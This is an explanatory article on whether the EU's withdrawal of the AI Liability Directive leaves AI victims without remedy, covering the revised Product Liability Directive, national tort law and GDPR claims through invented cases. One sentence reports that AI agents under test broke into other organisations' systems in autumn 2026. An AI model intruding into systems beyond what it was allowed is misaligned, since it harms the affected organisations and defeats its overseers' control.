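# Does the withdrawal of the EU AI Liability Directive leave people harmed by AI without a remedy?

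## What was withdrawn, and what critics said would be lost

The AI Liability Directive (AILD) was a proposed European Union law on compensation for harm from artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the draft in September 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. Consumer groups, digital rights organisations and several members of the European Parliament (MEPs) objected that people harmed by AI would lose protection.

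Critics of the withdrawal mostly raised a narrower concern than the objection that, without the AILD, victims have no remedy, meaning no legal route to compensation at all. For example, *Closing the gap* (2025), a European Student Think Tank policy brief on compensation for victims, treats the AILD as an opportunity to close a gap in the existing liability rules.

### Directives, fault and proof

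A directive sets a result that the EU's member states must achieve by passing their own laws, a step called transposition. A regulation binds everyone in the EU directly and in the same words. Most of the law on compensation is national tort law rather than either of these. Each of the 27 member states has its own tort rules, which decide when someone who has harmed another person must pay, even if the two never had a contract. Those rules are older than the AILD and never depended on it, so withdrawing the unadopted draft left them unchanged. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in January 2026 that fault-based AI claims "revert to national tort law". National tort law does govern those claims, but "revert" is slightly inaccurate because it governed them before the withdrawal too.

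Tort liability is mostly fault-based. The claimant has to show that the defendant intentionally or negligently broke a duty of care, and that this caused the damage. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable even after taking every reasonable precaution. The main EU example is product liability, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products. Consumers have had such claims since 1985, under rules that the EU updated in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The update, known as the revised Product Liability Directive (revised PLD), extends the rules to software and AI systems, and member states must apply it through national law by 9 December 2026.

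A rebuttable presumption changes who has to prove causation. Suppose a delivery company's AI-guided robot knocks down a cyclist, who sues the company for failing to supervise the robot. Ordinarily, the cyclist carries the burden of proof, so the cyclist loses if the evidence doesn't settle whether better supervision would have prevented the crash. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court takes the causal link as true unless the company disproves it.

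The AILD would have made claims that national law already allowed easier to prove, but created no new right to compensation. It would have done this through a rebuttable presumption and a power for courts to order the disclosure of evidence. It left member states to decide whether liability should be strict or fault-based, as the legal scholar Cristina Frattone pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

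### What the critics wrote

BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, responded on 12 February 2025, the day after the announcement. In *EU Commission work plan scraps key consumer-relevant files* (2025), its director general, Agustín Reyna, said consumers need to be sure that "someone will be held accountable when something goes wrong", and asked how the Commission would now ensure this. Reyna did not say that consumers had lost the ability to sue.

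The most detailed complaint came two months later in BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), dated 7 April and also signed by ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), CDT Europe, Enforce and Mozilla. The signatories wrote of "legal gaps" and asked for a "fairer, simpler path to compensation". In the full text, which CDT Europe published, they argued that it is "very difficult, if not impossible" for most people to prove that an AI operator's faulty behaviour led to their harm. Their two examples were a consumer who suspects an insurer's AI system of discrimination and a welfare claimant who loses benefits after an automated risk assessment. They added that the revised PLD does not allow claims against deployers, such as a bank, insurer or public body that uses someone else's AI system, and does not apply to discrimination.

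The letter comes closest to the strong claim with the words "if not impossible". They deserve some weight, since a claim that nobody can prove is of little use to the person who holds it. But the signatories also conceded that certain national regimes "might adequately protect consumers and individuals", and complained that others do not. That difference could not exist if people had no remedy in any member state. The signatories also asked that any replacement include, at a minimum, liability without fault. The AILD did not include it, so part of what they described as missing would have been missing even if the proposal had passed.

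Axel Voss, a German MEP from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was the rapporteur, the member who steers a file through Parliament. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would bring "legal uncertainty, corporate power imbalances, and a Wild West approach to AI liability", as Kroet reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*. "Wild West" suggests an absence of law, but his next sentence described something close to the opposite, a "fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems" that would suffocate European start-ups.

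In April 2025 Voss wrote to the Commission with Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. They feared legal fragmentation and weaker protection for individuals, according to MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025). Weaker protection is a real loss, but it does not mean that people have no protection. They proposed updating the AILD and including it in the digital simplification package that the Commission had promised for the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

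Some commentators used harsher language. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, says the withdrawal leaves a "gaping hole" and victims face "daunting legal and technical barriers". But it also says each of the 27 national regimes offers victims "various ways to claim damages", and objects that these ways differ and cost too much to use. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, writing in a personal capacity in CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, predicted "weak practical redress for many victims". He argued that victims cannot see the logs, model documentation or training choices, and that many AI harms involve small sums, so people with valid claims either never bring them or spend years fighting over disclosure. The civil law professor Wendehorst (2022), in *AI liability in Europe*, wrote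 of "under-compensation" in the month the proposal came out, and that term describes most of these complaints more accurately than "no remedy" does.

In an interview with the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Peter Craddock, a partner at the law firm Keller and Heckman, asked whether victims of AI discrimination now had no recourse and answered, "Of course not". He said one has to look at the national regime, and that differences between countries do not usually mean massive differences in outcome. The open letter's signatories disagree with his second point, but neither they nor Craddock offered figures.

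### From proposal to withdrawal

The AILD was already the cautious option when the Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022. In 2020 Parliament had adopted a resolution, drafted by Voss, asking for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission's draft dealt with proof instead. Work on it then stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and in July 2024 the Commission circulated a version with wording that matched the Act's, according to the file history in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In September 2024 Parliament's research service recommended a much broader measure, a regulation on liability for software in general.

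By then the directive had little support. Nearly two years after the proposal, *EU AI Liability Directive on hold*, by the law firm Linklaters, described both Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, as doubtful that the project was still suitable. The Council had held only preliminary discussions. In a debate in early 2025, Voss, the rapporteur, defended the text but said that if it created no added value for businesses, consumers or member states, "we will consider dropping it", as Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

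The European Commission then listed the AILD among its planned withdrawals in its *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) of 11 February. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and promised to consider whether to make a new proposal or try a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič described the list as an invitation to debate, and said the Commission could still keep the AILD if Parliament and the Council committed to serious work on it. They did not, and the Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

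Eight days later Parliament published a study that found both the AILD and the revised PLD insufficient for high-risk AI and called for a dedicated strict liability regime, as lawyers reported in Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The study came too late to affect the AILD.

The withdrawal took formal effect on 6 October 2025, when the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, as notice C/2025/5423. Parliament could still have challenged it at the EU's Court of Justice, but its Legal Affairs Committee voted against doing so on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* reported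 that the majority was "overwhelming" and that the centre-right, to which Voss belongs, solidly opposed a challenge. A lawsuit would probably have failed anyway. Frattone had judged that, on existing case law, the Court would likely uphold a withdrawal for which the Commission gave adequate reasons.

The argument that American pressure contributed to the withdrawal rests on timing. The announcement came just after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation, and the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak later told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump. Frattone allowed that US opposition may have influenced the decision but noted that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit, which the record of 2024 supports. Voss instead suspected industry lobbyists but was also guessing, saying that the answer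 "likely lies" there.

### The case against the proposal

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the decision before the Legal Affairs Committee in April 2025. "With a directive, member states implement the rules in different ways," Virkkunen said, as Kroet reported in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*. Virkkunen preferred regulations and wanted the AI Act fully in place before the Commission proposed anything new. This is a decent reply to the complaint about fragmentation, because the AILD would have left most of the 27 tort laws as they were. Frattone, who on balance regretted the withdrawal, agreed that vague thresholds in the text put harmonisation at risk. But Virkkunen's point supports a stronger law, which the CEPS commentary wanted and MEPs were still asking for eighteen months later.

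Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, wrote the opinion of Parliament's consumer protection committee and called the AILD "premature and unnecessary". According to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, the committee argued that the EU should first see how the AI Act and the revised PLD work, and that the Commission's impact assessment relied on hypothetical scenarios instead of real-world data. The second criticism is fair, because evidence about actual victims who tried to claim and failed was scarce. But the same shortage makes it hard to show that existing law is enough. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal on the same committee, told the April hearing that product liability and national tort law give consumers enough opportunities to file claims. Of all the politicians' statements, this one contradicts the strong claim most directly,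 though consumers' being able to file claims does not mean they are likely to win.

The argument over the AILD resumed in autumn 2026, after AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Lawmakers had called for the AILD's revival in parliamentary question E-10-2026-003743, and the subject reached the full Parliament on 22 October (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

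Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the chamber that the Commission had supported its own proposal but national governments had not. "There was a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward", he said. The file's slow progress fits that account, but the governments never took an official position, and Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had been interested in continuing. Síkela also said that the AI Act and the revised PLD already cover certain aspects of liability, a more modest claim than Hahn's.

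Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese social democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in the same debate. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her argument is at least arguable as a point about preventing harm, but it doesn't help someone who has already been harmed. Benifei pointed out that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, and Frattone found that the Act gives individuals little beyond a right to an explanation and a right to complain to the authorities. Opponents of a new law have a stronger argument when they cite product liability and tort law, as Hahn did.

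Van Sparrentak, on the other side, argued that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and asked why AI companies should be treated differently. The comparison fits the revised PLD better than the AILD, because a charger's manufacturer is liable under strict product liability, which the revised PLD extends to the makers of AI systems whether or not anyone revives the withdrawn proposal. Van Sparrentak also asked for something new, a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI as well.

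## Claiming compensation from the maker of an AI product

The articles of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised PLD, set out the conditions for a claim. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles, guide courts in interpreting them. National laws have to reproduce the rules in the articles, so the articles show roughly what a claimant in any member state should be able to expect.

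In an invented case, Lena lives in Germany and buys a wall-mounted heating controller in March 2027. Its AI software learns when she is at home and runs her electric radiators accordingly. The manufacturer is in Taiwan, and a Dutch importer first supplied the device to a shop in February 2027. In October 2028 the manufacturer sends out a software update. One night in January 2029, with the controller set to 20°C, a radiator runs at full power for hours. Lena burns her hand on it, and the heat ruins her curtains and part of the floor. She pays €250 in medical costs, loses €900 in wages and has €400 of property damage. The controller, which cost €180, is useless.

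### Who can claim, and for which harm

Lena can claim because she is a natural person (Articles 1 and 5). A company whose office was scorched could not. She doesn't have to be the buyer, so a guest hurt by the radiator would have the same right. An insurer that has paid Lena's costs can take over her claim, though, and EU or national law may allow a consumer organisation to bring it for her.

Article 6 of the directive limits compensation to a closed list of harms:

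- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

Psychological harm has to be serious enough to affect the person's general state of health, and a doctor has to certify it (recital 21). Distress at a chatbot's behaviour would not be enough. If a defective product destroys a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work, the owner can claim for the laptop, but not for any files on it that were used even partly for work (recital 22).

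Lena's burn and property damage are both on the list, and compensation covers all material losses that follow from them, so she can claim €250 + €900 + €400 = €1,550. The €180 controller is excluded, and she would have to take that up with the shop. Whether she also gets money for pain depends on national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues at Covington, 2025) reports that Germany's draft allowed such compensation under its general civil law rules.

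Pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim (recital 24). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault when the agent injures someone, but not when the agent only loses the customer's money.

### Which companies are liable

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Software counts whether it sits in a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription (recital 13). The same recital treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. "Provider" is the AI Act's term for the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name.

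Information, however, is not a product. A chatbot is software, but if it gives a user dangerous medical advice, the harm comes from the content of the answer. The directive does not settle whether a court should treat such advice as a software defect or as bad information.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. If the Taiwanese manufacturer had built a volunteer's free code into the controller, Lena could not sue the volunteer, but the manufacturer would be liable for the defect in that code (recital 15).

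Under Article 8, Lena doesn't have to sue the manufacturer in Taiwan. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too, as is any representative the manufacturer has authorised in the EU. If there is neither, the firm that stores, packs or ships the goods (the "fulfilment service provider") is liable. If Lena can't find any liable company in the EU, she can ask the shop to name one or to name its own supplier, and the shop becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. However, a foreign company that sells access to an AI system directly over the internet may have no importer or fulfilment service provider, which may leave the claimant with nobody in the EU to sue.

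BEUC objects in its open letter that the revised PLD does not allow claims against deployers. This is right about most deployers but slightly too broad. It is true of a deployer that simply uses someone else's product; the Austrian blogger and app developer Januschewsky (2026), for example, considers in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer. But Article 4 also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and Article 8 extends this to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that builds its own diagnostic system could therefore be liable to a patient whom the system injures.

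### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires (Article 7). The test concerns safety rather than quality, so a heating controller that only wastes electricity is not defective, but one that heats a radiator to a dangerous temperature when set to 20°C is. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in the manual, because warnings do not make an unsafe product safe (recital 31).

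Article 7 requires courts to consider several factors that matter particularly for AI. One is how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements, recalls, and the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so a connected device may leave its control years after the sale.

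Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. If Lena's manufacturer fixes the fault in February 2029, she can't win by pointing to the fix alone.

### How the claimant proves it

Under Article 10, Lena still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The damage is easy to show, but the evidence about the defect is probably on the manufacturer's servers.

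Under Article 9, once Lena has sued and presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant can't refuse outright on the ground of trade secrets, but the court can protect them, for example by restricting who sees the documents. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. This is a considerable change in some countries. German civil procedure, for instance, has generally had no disclosure duty this broad, according to Mondaq's *New Product Liability Directive*.

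The directive does not regulate disclosure before a lawsuit or by third parties (recital 43), so unless national law offers more, Lena has to sue before she can see the logs. National drafts also differ on how far the disclosure duty goes. Freeman and colleagues reported that the Danish draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while the Finnish draft rules this out and excludes fines for defendants who don't comply.

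A defendant who withholds evidence still takes a risk, because Article 10 attaches a rebuttable presumption to the refusal. It contains five such presumptions in all:

| What has to be established | What the court then presumes | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective | Art. 10(2)(a) |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | Art. 10(2)(b) |
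| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective | Art. 10(2)(c) |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage | Art. 10(3) |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Art. 10(4) |

Lena would first argue that the controller obviously malfunctioned, because it was set to 20°C but ran a radiator at full power all night. If the court accepts this, it presumes a defect. It then also presumes that the defect caused the damage, because burns and scorched floors are typical results of overheating. She might win without anyone explaining what went wrong in the software.

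Suppose instead that the importer Lena has sued blames a broken switch in the radiator. It is then no longer obvious that the controller malfunctioned, so Lena asks for the controller's logs. If the importer has them but refuses to hand them over, the court presumes a defect. If it hands them over and neither she nor her expert can trace the fault through the AI software, she can rely on Article 10(4), the provision most clearly written with AI in mind. Machine learning is one of the examples of complex technology in Recital 48. Under that recital, a claimant has to argue that proof would be excessively difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

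She still has to show that a defect was likely. This is a lower standard than many national courts normally apply, but she needs some evidence, such as reports from other owners whose radiators overheated after the same update, or an engineer's finding that the switch works. The presumptions make her case easier to prove, but if the engineer charges €2,000, she has to risk more than the €1,550 she hopes to win.

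Courts may also disagree about what "excessive" means. Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording in their draft laws, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although Article 3 of the directive generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules.

### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose only after the product went on the market (Article 11). This rule is sensible for an ordinary kettle but would have excused many defects in software, so the defence is not available if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer sent the October 2028 update itself, so it can't use the defence that the controller was safe when it left the factory.

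The development risk defence is more of a threat to claims by people harmed by AI. A company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A manufacturer might argue this about a model whose behaviour surprised everyone. This is hard to prove, because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company itself knew (recital 52), and the relevant period includes the time when the product was still within the manufacturer's control. Member states may also keep existing rules that exclude the defence, as Reed Smith expected Finland to do. Germany retains the defence except for genetic engineering products.

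A court can reduce or refuse Lena's compensation if she was partly at fault, for instance because she negligently ignored an update that would have fixed the problem. It can't reduce her compensation on the grounds that a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm (Article 13). The manufacturer can't exclude its liability in the terms of use (Article 15).

Lena has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company liable for it. If she learns all this in March 2029, she has until March 2032. She must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, so by February 2037, or within 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification of the product starts a new ten-year period.

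### The same burn under the 1985 directive

The 1985 directive, which the revised PLD replaces, covered property damage only above €500. In Austria this threshold works as a deductible, as Januschewsky noted, so a claimant with €700 of property damage gets €200. Lena's €400 is below the threshold, so she could not recover it whether or not the threshold works as a deductible. Personal injury has no such threshold.

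| Lena's loss | Revised PLD | 1985 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | €250 | €250 |
| Lost wages | €900 | €900 |
| Curtains and floor | €400 | €0 |
| The controller itself | €0 | €0 |
| Total | €1,550 | €1,150 |

The older law differs in ways that matter more than the €400. It has no disclosure duty and none of the presumptions in Article 10, so Lena would depend on whatever help German procedure gave her. It also lets a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, with no exception for software. If the October 2028 update introduced the fault, she might get nothing from the manufacturer under product liability law.

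Lawyers also disputed whether software counted as a product under the old rules. Lena's controller is a physical object, so this would hardly affect her. If she had downloaded an AI app to run radiators she already owned, the developer could have argued that the app was not a product, and her claim might have failed on that point.

### Which products fall under the new law

Which regime applies depends on when the product first went on the EU market, not when it was bought or caused injury. As first published, Article 2 applied the revised PLD to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while Article 21 kept the old law for products placed on the market before that date. A product launched on 9 December itself would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, changed Article 2 to read "after 8 December 2026".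 Products placed on the market on or after 9 December therefore come under the new rules, and earlier products stay under the old ones.

This affects more people than it may seem, because supplying a product for distribution is enough to place it on the market. If the Dutch importer had delivered Lena's controller to the shop on 8 December 2026, the 1985 rules would govern her claim, even though she bought it three months later and burned her hand more than two years later. Those rules also have a ten-year limit, so people could still be bringing claims under them in 2036.

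It is less clear whether the new law covers AI systems that were already online before the cut-off. Under recital 40, when an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as made available when the change is made. Where no safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. A chatbot launched in 2025 could plausibly come under the new law after such a modification, but Article 2 does not say so explicitly, and developers will probably contest it.

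### When a member state misses the deadline

Reed Smith counted three member states that had completed transposition by late summer 2026: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament was due to vote on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and it passed the law, according to the governing coalition's statement *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). This brings the total to at least four, and it may be higher by now, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were also on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. Most of the 27 member states, however, were still far from finishing a few months before the deadline.

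Austria was among the late countries. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October and consultation closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill on parliament's website on 4 December. Until a new law passes, Austria's existing product liability act, the *Produkthaftungsgesetz* (1988), remains in force.

Suppose Lena lives in Vienna and Austria still has no new law when she sues. She can't enforce the directive directly against the importer. The EU's Court of Justice has long refused to let claimants do this against private parties, because a directive binds only member states. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), an Italian consumer wanted to cancel a language course she had signed up for at Milan's main railway station. An EU directive provided for a right to cancel, but Italy had not transposed it, so she could not use it against the company. The Court reasoned that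 allowing this would let the EU impose obligations on individuals through directives, when the treaties reserve that power for regulations. The position is different if the defendant is a public body, such as a state hospital that built its own AI system, because a state can't benefit from its own failure to transpose a directive.

Lena still has her claim under the 1988 act, and the Court's case law gives her two ways to improve on it. Once the deadline has passed, Austrian courts must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can. This could help her with open questions, such as what safety a buyer may expect from a device that learns. However, this duty doesn't require a court to contradict the plain words of a statute. The €500 deductible is a fixed number, so a court can't remove it by interpretation. The act also defines a product as a physical thing, so it would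 be difficult to include an app.

She could also sue Austria. Since *Francovich* in 1991, a state that fails to transpose a directive has had to compensate people for their losses if the directive was meant to give them rights, the breach was sufficiently serious and it directly caused the loss. The Court held in *Dillenkofer* (1996) that taking no measures by the deadline is sufficiently serious in itself. The €400 for her curtains and floor would be a fairly clear case, since only the old deductible prevents her from recovering it. If she lost the whole claim for lack of proof, it would be much harder, because she would have to persuade a court that the missing presumptions would have changed the result.

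Suing the state over €400 is unappealing, and Lena may not need to. Austria's draft would apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If parliament keeps that wording when it passes the law late, the new rules may apply retroactively to her controller.

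## Claiming when product liability does not apply

Lena has a product liability claim because the controller burned her hand and damaged her floor. AI systems can also cause people to lose money, a job or their reputation without injuring anyone, and the revised PLD gives no claim for those losses alone. But Article 2 of the PLD preserves rights under data protection law, contract law and national tort law.

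| Harm outside the revised PLD | Remaining route | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Pure economic loss | Contract, fault-based tort law, or data protection law if someone misused personal data | German tort law covers it only in special cases |
| Discrimination | Equality law | The victim needs facts that suggest unequal treatment |
| Breach of privacy | Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation | The victim must prove damage, and awards tend to be small |
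| A company's losses | Contract or tort law | Contracts often cap liability, and outsiders have no contract |
| Careless use of a product that is not defective | Fault-based tort law, or contract | The victim must show what a careful deployer would have done |

Careless use of AI can injure people even when the product has no defect. Suppose a clinic screens a child with a skin cancer app that its maker tested and approved only for adults, and the app misses a tumour. The app works as its maker promised, so it is probably not defective, but the child can sue the clinic in both Germany and France. She has to show that the clinic was careless, and the app's instructions would help her do so. Frattone pointed out in Verfassungsblog that courts can use duties under the AI Act as a benchmark for fault, and these include using high-risk systems according to their instructions. German law also presumes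 a medical error when a risk that the clinic could fully control injures a patient.

Whether people can recover lost money depends largely on the contract. ActuIA reported that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses themselves. People who have no contract with the company that caused the loss must rely on tort law, which differs greatly between member states.

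### Lost money in German and French tort law

Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who unlawfully injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right", intentionally or negligently, must pay for the resulting damage. Courts count the right of personality, which covers reputation and privacy, as an "other right". Purely financial loss is not covered. In two classic cases about severed power cables, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) refused compensation to a factory that had only lost production, but allowed it to a poultry farm because the eggs that spoiled in its incubator were property. The rule stops one mistake from creating an unlimited number of claims, though it can seem arbitrary in borderline cases.

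Under Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage to another person must repair it, and Article 1241 extends this to negligence. Article 1240 does not restrict claims to listed types of damage, so lost money counts like any other damage. French courts keep the number of claims down by requiring that the damage be certain and direct.

Samira, another invented claimant, applies for a loan on which the bank would normally charge her €7,000 in interest. A credit agency's AI system has mixed up her file with that of another woman with the same name, who doesn't pay her bills. The agency sends the bank a bad score and the bank turns Samira down. She borrows elsewhere and pays €15,000 in interest, €8,000 more than the bank would normally have charged.

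In Germany, section 823(1) is unlikely to get Samira the €8,000, because she has lost only money. Section 824 is more promising because it covers careless untrue statements of fact that endanger someone's credit, even if the loss is purely economic. If the agency told the bank about the namesake's unpaid bills, it made an untrue statement about her. If it sent only a score, it can cite older BGH case law that treats scores as opinions. LG Bayreuth rejected that view in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), partly because the agency in that case had described its scores as the result of a scientific procedure, but a regional court can't overrule the BGH.

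Samira could also use section 823(2), which gives a claim against anyone who culpably breaks a law meant to protect the victim. The regional court in Bamberg held in *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025) that the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions is such a law. But the court used this to order the agency to stop, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a claimant could recover extra interest this way.

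In France, Samira can in principle recover her €8,000. She has to show that a careful agency would not have merged the two files, which should be easy if the two women have different dates of birth. She also has to show that the bank would otherwise have lent to her. If this remains uncertain, a French court can compensate her for the lost chance. If it put the chance at 70%, she would receive 70% of €8,000, or €5,600. German courts don't generally compensate for lost chances.

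France has no private credit agency comparable to Germany's Schufa, and banks there usually score applicants themselves, so Samira would probably sue the bank. She would have to argue that it handled her data carelessly, because France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held in 2006 that a bank is free to refuse credit without giving reasons. The bank would reply that it could have refused her anyway.

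Samira does have one advantage in France, where a judge can order evidence to be secured before a lawsuit if the claimant has a legitimate reason (Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure). She could ask for the scoring records before deciding whether to sue.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives Samira the same claim in both countries, and it covers both financial loss and non-material harm such as distress. It is probably her best route in Germany. She must prove that the agency broke the GDPR, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused it. She doesn't have to prove fault, because the agency escapes liability only by showing that it was not in any way responsible. If the bank also broke the GDPR, she can sue it too.

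The breach should be easy to prove. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Samira can demand a free copy of her file, which should show the namesake's debts. Causation is harder to prove. The bank may say that it refused her because of her income, so she needs something like a refusal letter that mentions the score. She also has to show that the bank would have offered her the cheaper loan and that she couldn't have found a better loan than the one she took.

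Most German claimants have relied on another part of the GDPR, Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) explains that people affected then have the right to human review, to state their view and to contest the decision. German courts have since disagreed about who has to prove that the lender relied on the score.

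Several banks had refused the claimant small consumer loans, mostly of €2,500 to €3,000. On 29 April 2025 the Bayreuth regional court made her case easier to prove by presuming that businesses which pay for a score also rely on it. It awarded her €3,000 in non-material damages and €453.87 in lawyers' fees, and ordered the agency to tell her what each score would have been without each piece of data. She still had to name specific refusals, and the judge went through the list of enquiries with her.

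Even so, she probably did not come out ahead. Because she had asked for much more than she got, the court made her pay three quarters of the costs, or roughly €4,000 on Germany's statutory fee scales. The Bamberg claimant won €1,000 on 26 March 2025 and had to pay 63% of the costs. Both awards were for non-material harm, so neither tested a claim for extra interest like Samira's. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that Schufa said it would appeal both, and that claimants had so far sued only Schufa and never a bank.

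Higher regional courts were much stricter. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) holds that the mere possibility of a score influencing the decision is not enough. In OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the claimant only vaguely suspected that a score had cost him a tenancy. The judges said they intended to dismiss his appeal. They noted that another applicant might have offered more rent, and saw no reason to make the agency prove anything about a third party's decision.

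The BGH took up the question on 21 October 2026, when it set aside the judgments in four Schufa cases and sent them back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the test is whether the business made its decision depend mainly on the score. The article's headline calls the ruling a win for the data collectors, which seems one-sided. Schufa doesn't have to disclose more for now, but Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reported that the court also strengthened consumers' position on proof. The four cases are about explanations rather than compensation, but Samira would have to prove much the same thing about her bank. The higher regional courts' strict approach may therefore not survive.

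### Discrimination and the AI Act's rights

If the agency's system mixes up people with Arabic names more often than others, because officials spell those names in several ways, Samira might have a claim for indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. EU law prohibits discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin and sex in access to services, including loans. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, the EU directives apply only to work, though some national laws go further.

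Equality law already shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. The Court of Justice applied this idea to an opaque pay system in the 1989 *Danfoss* case. It held that where nobody could tell how the system worked and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

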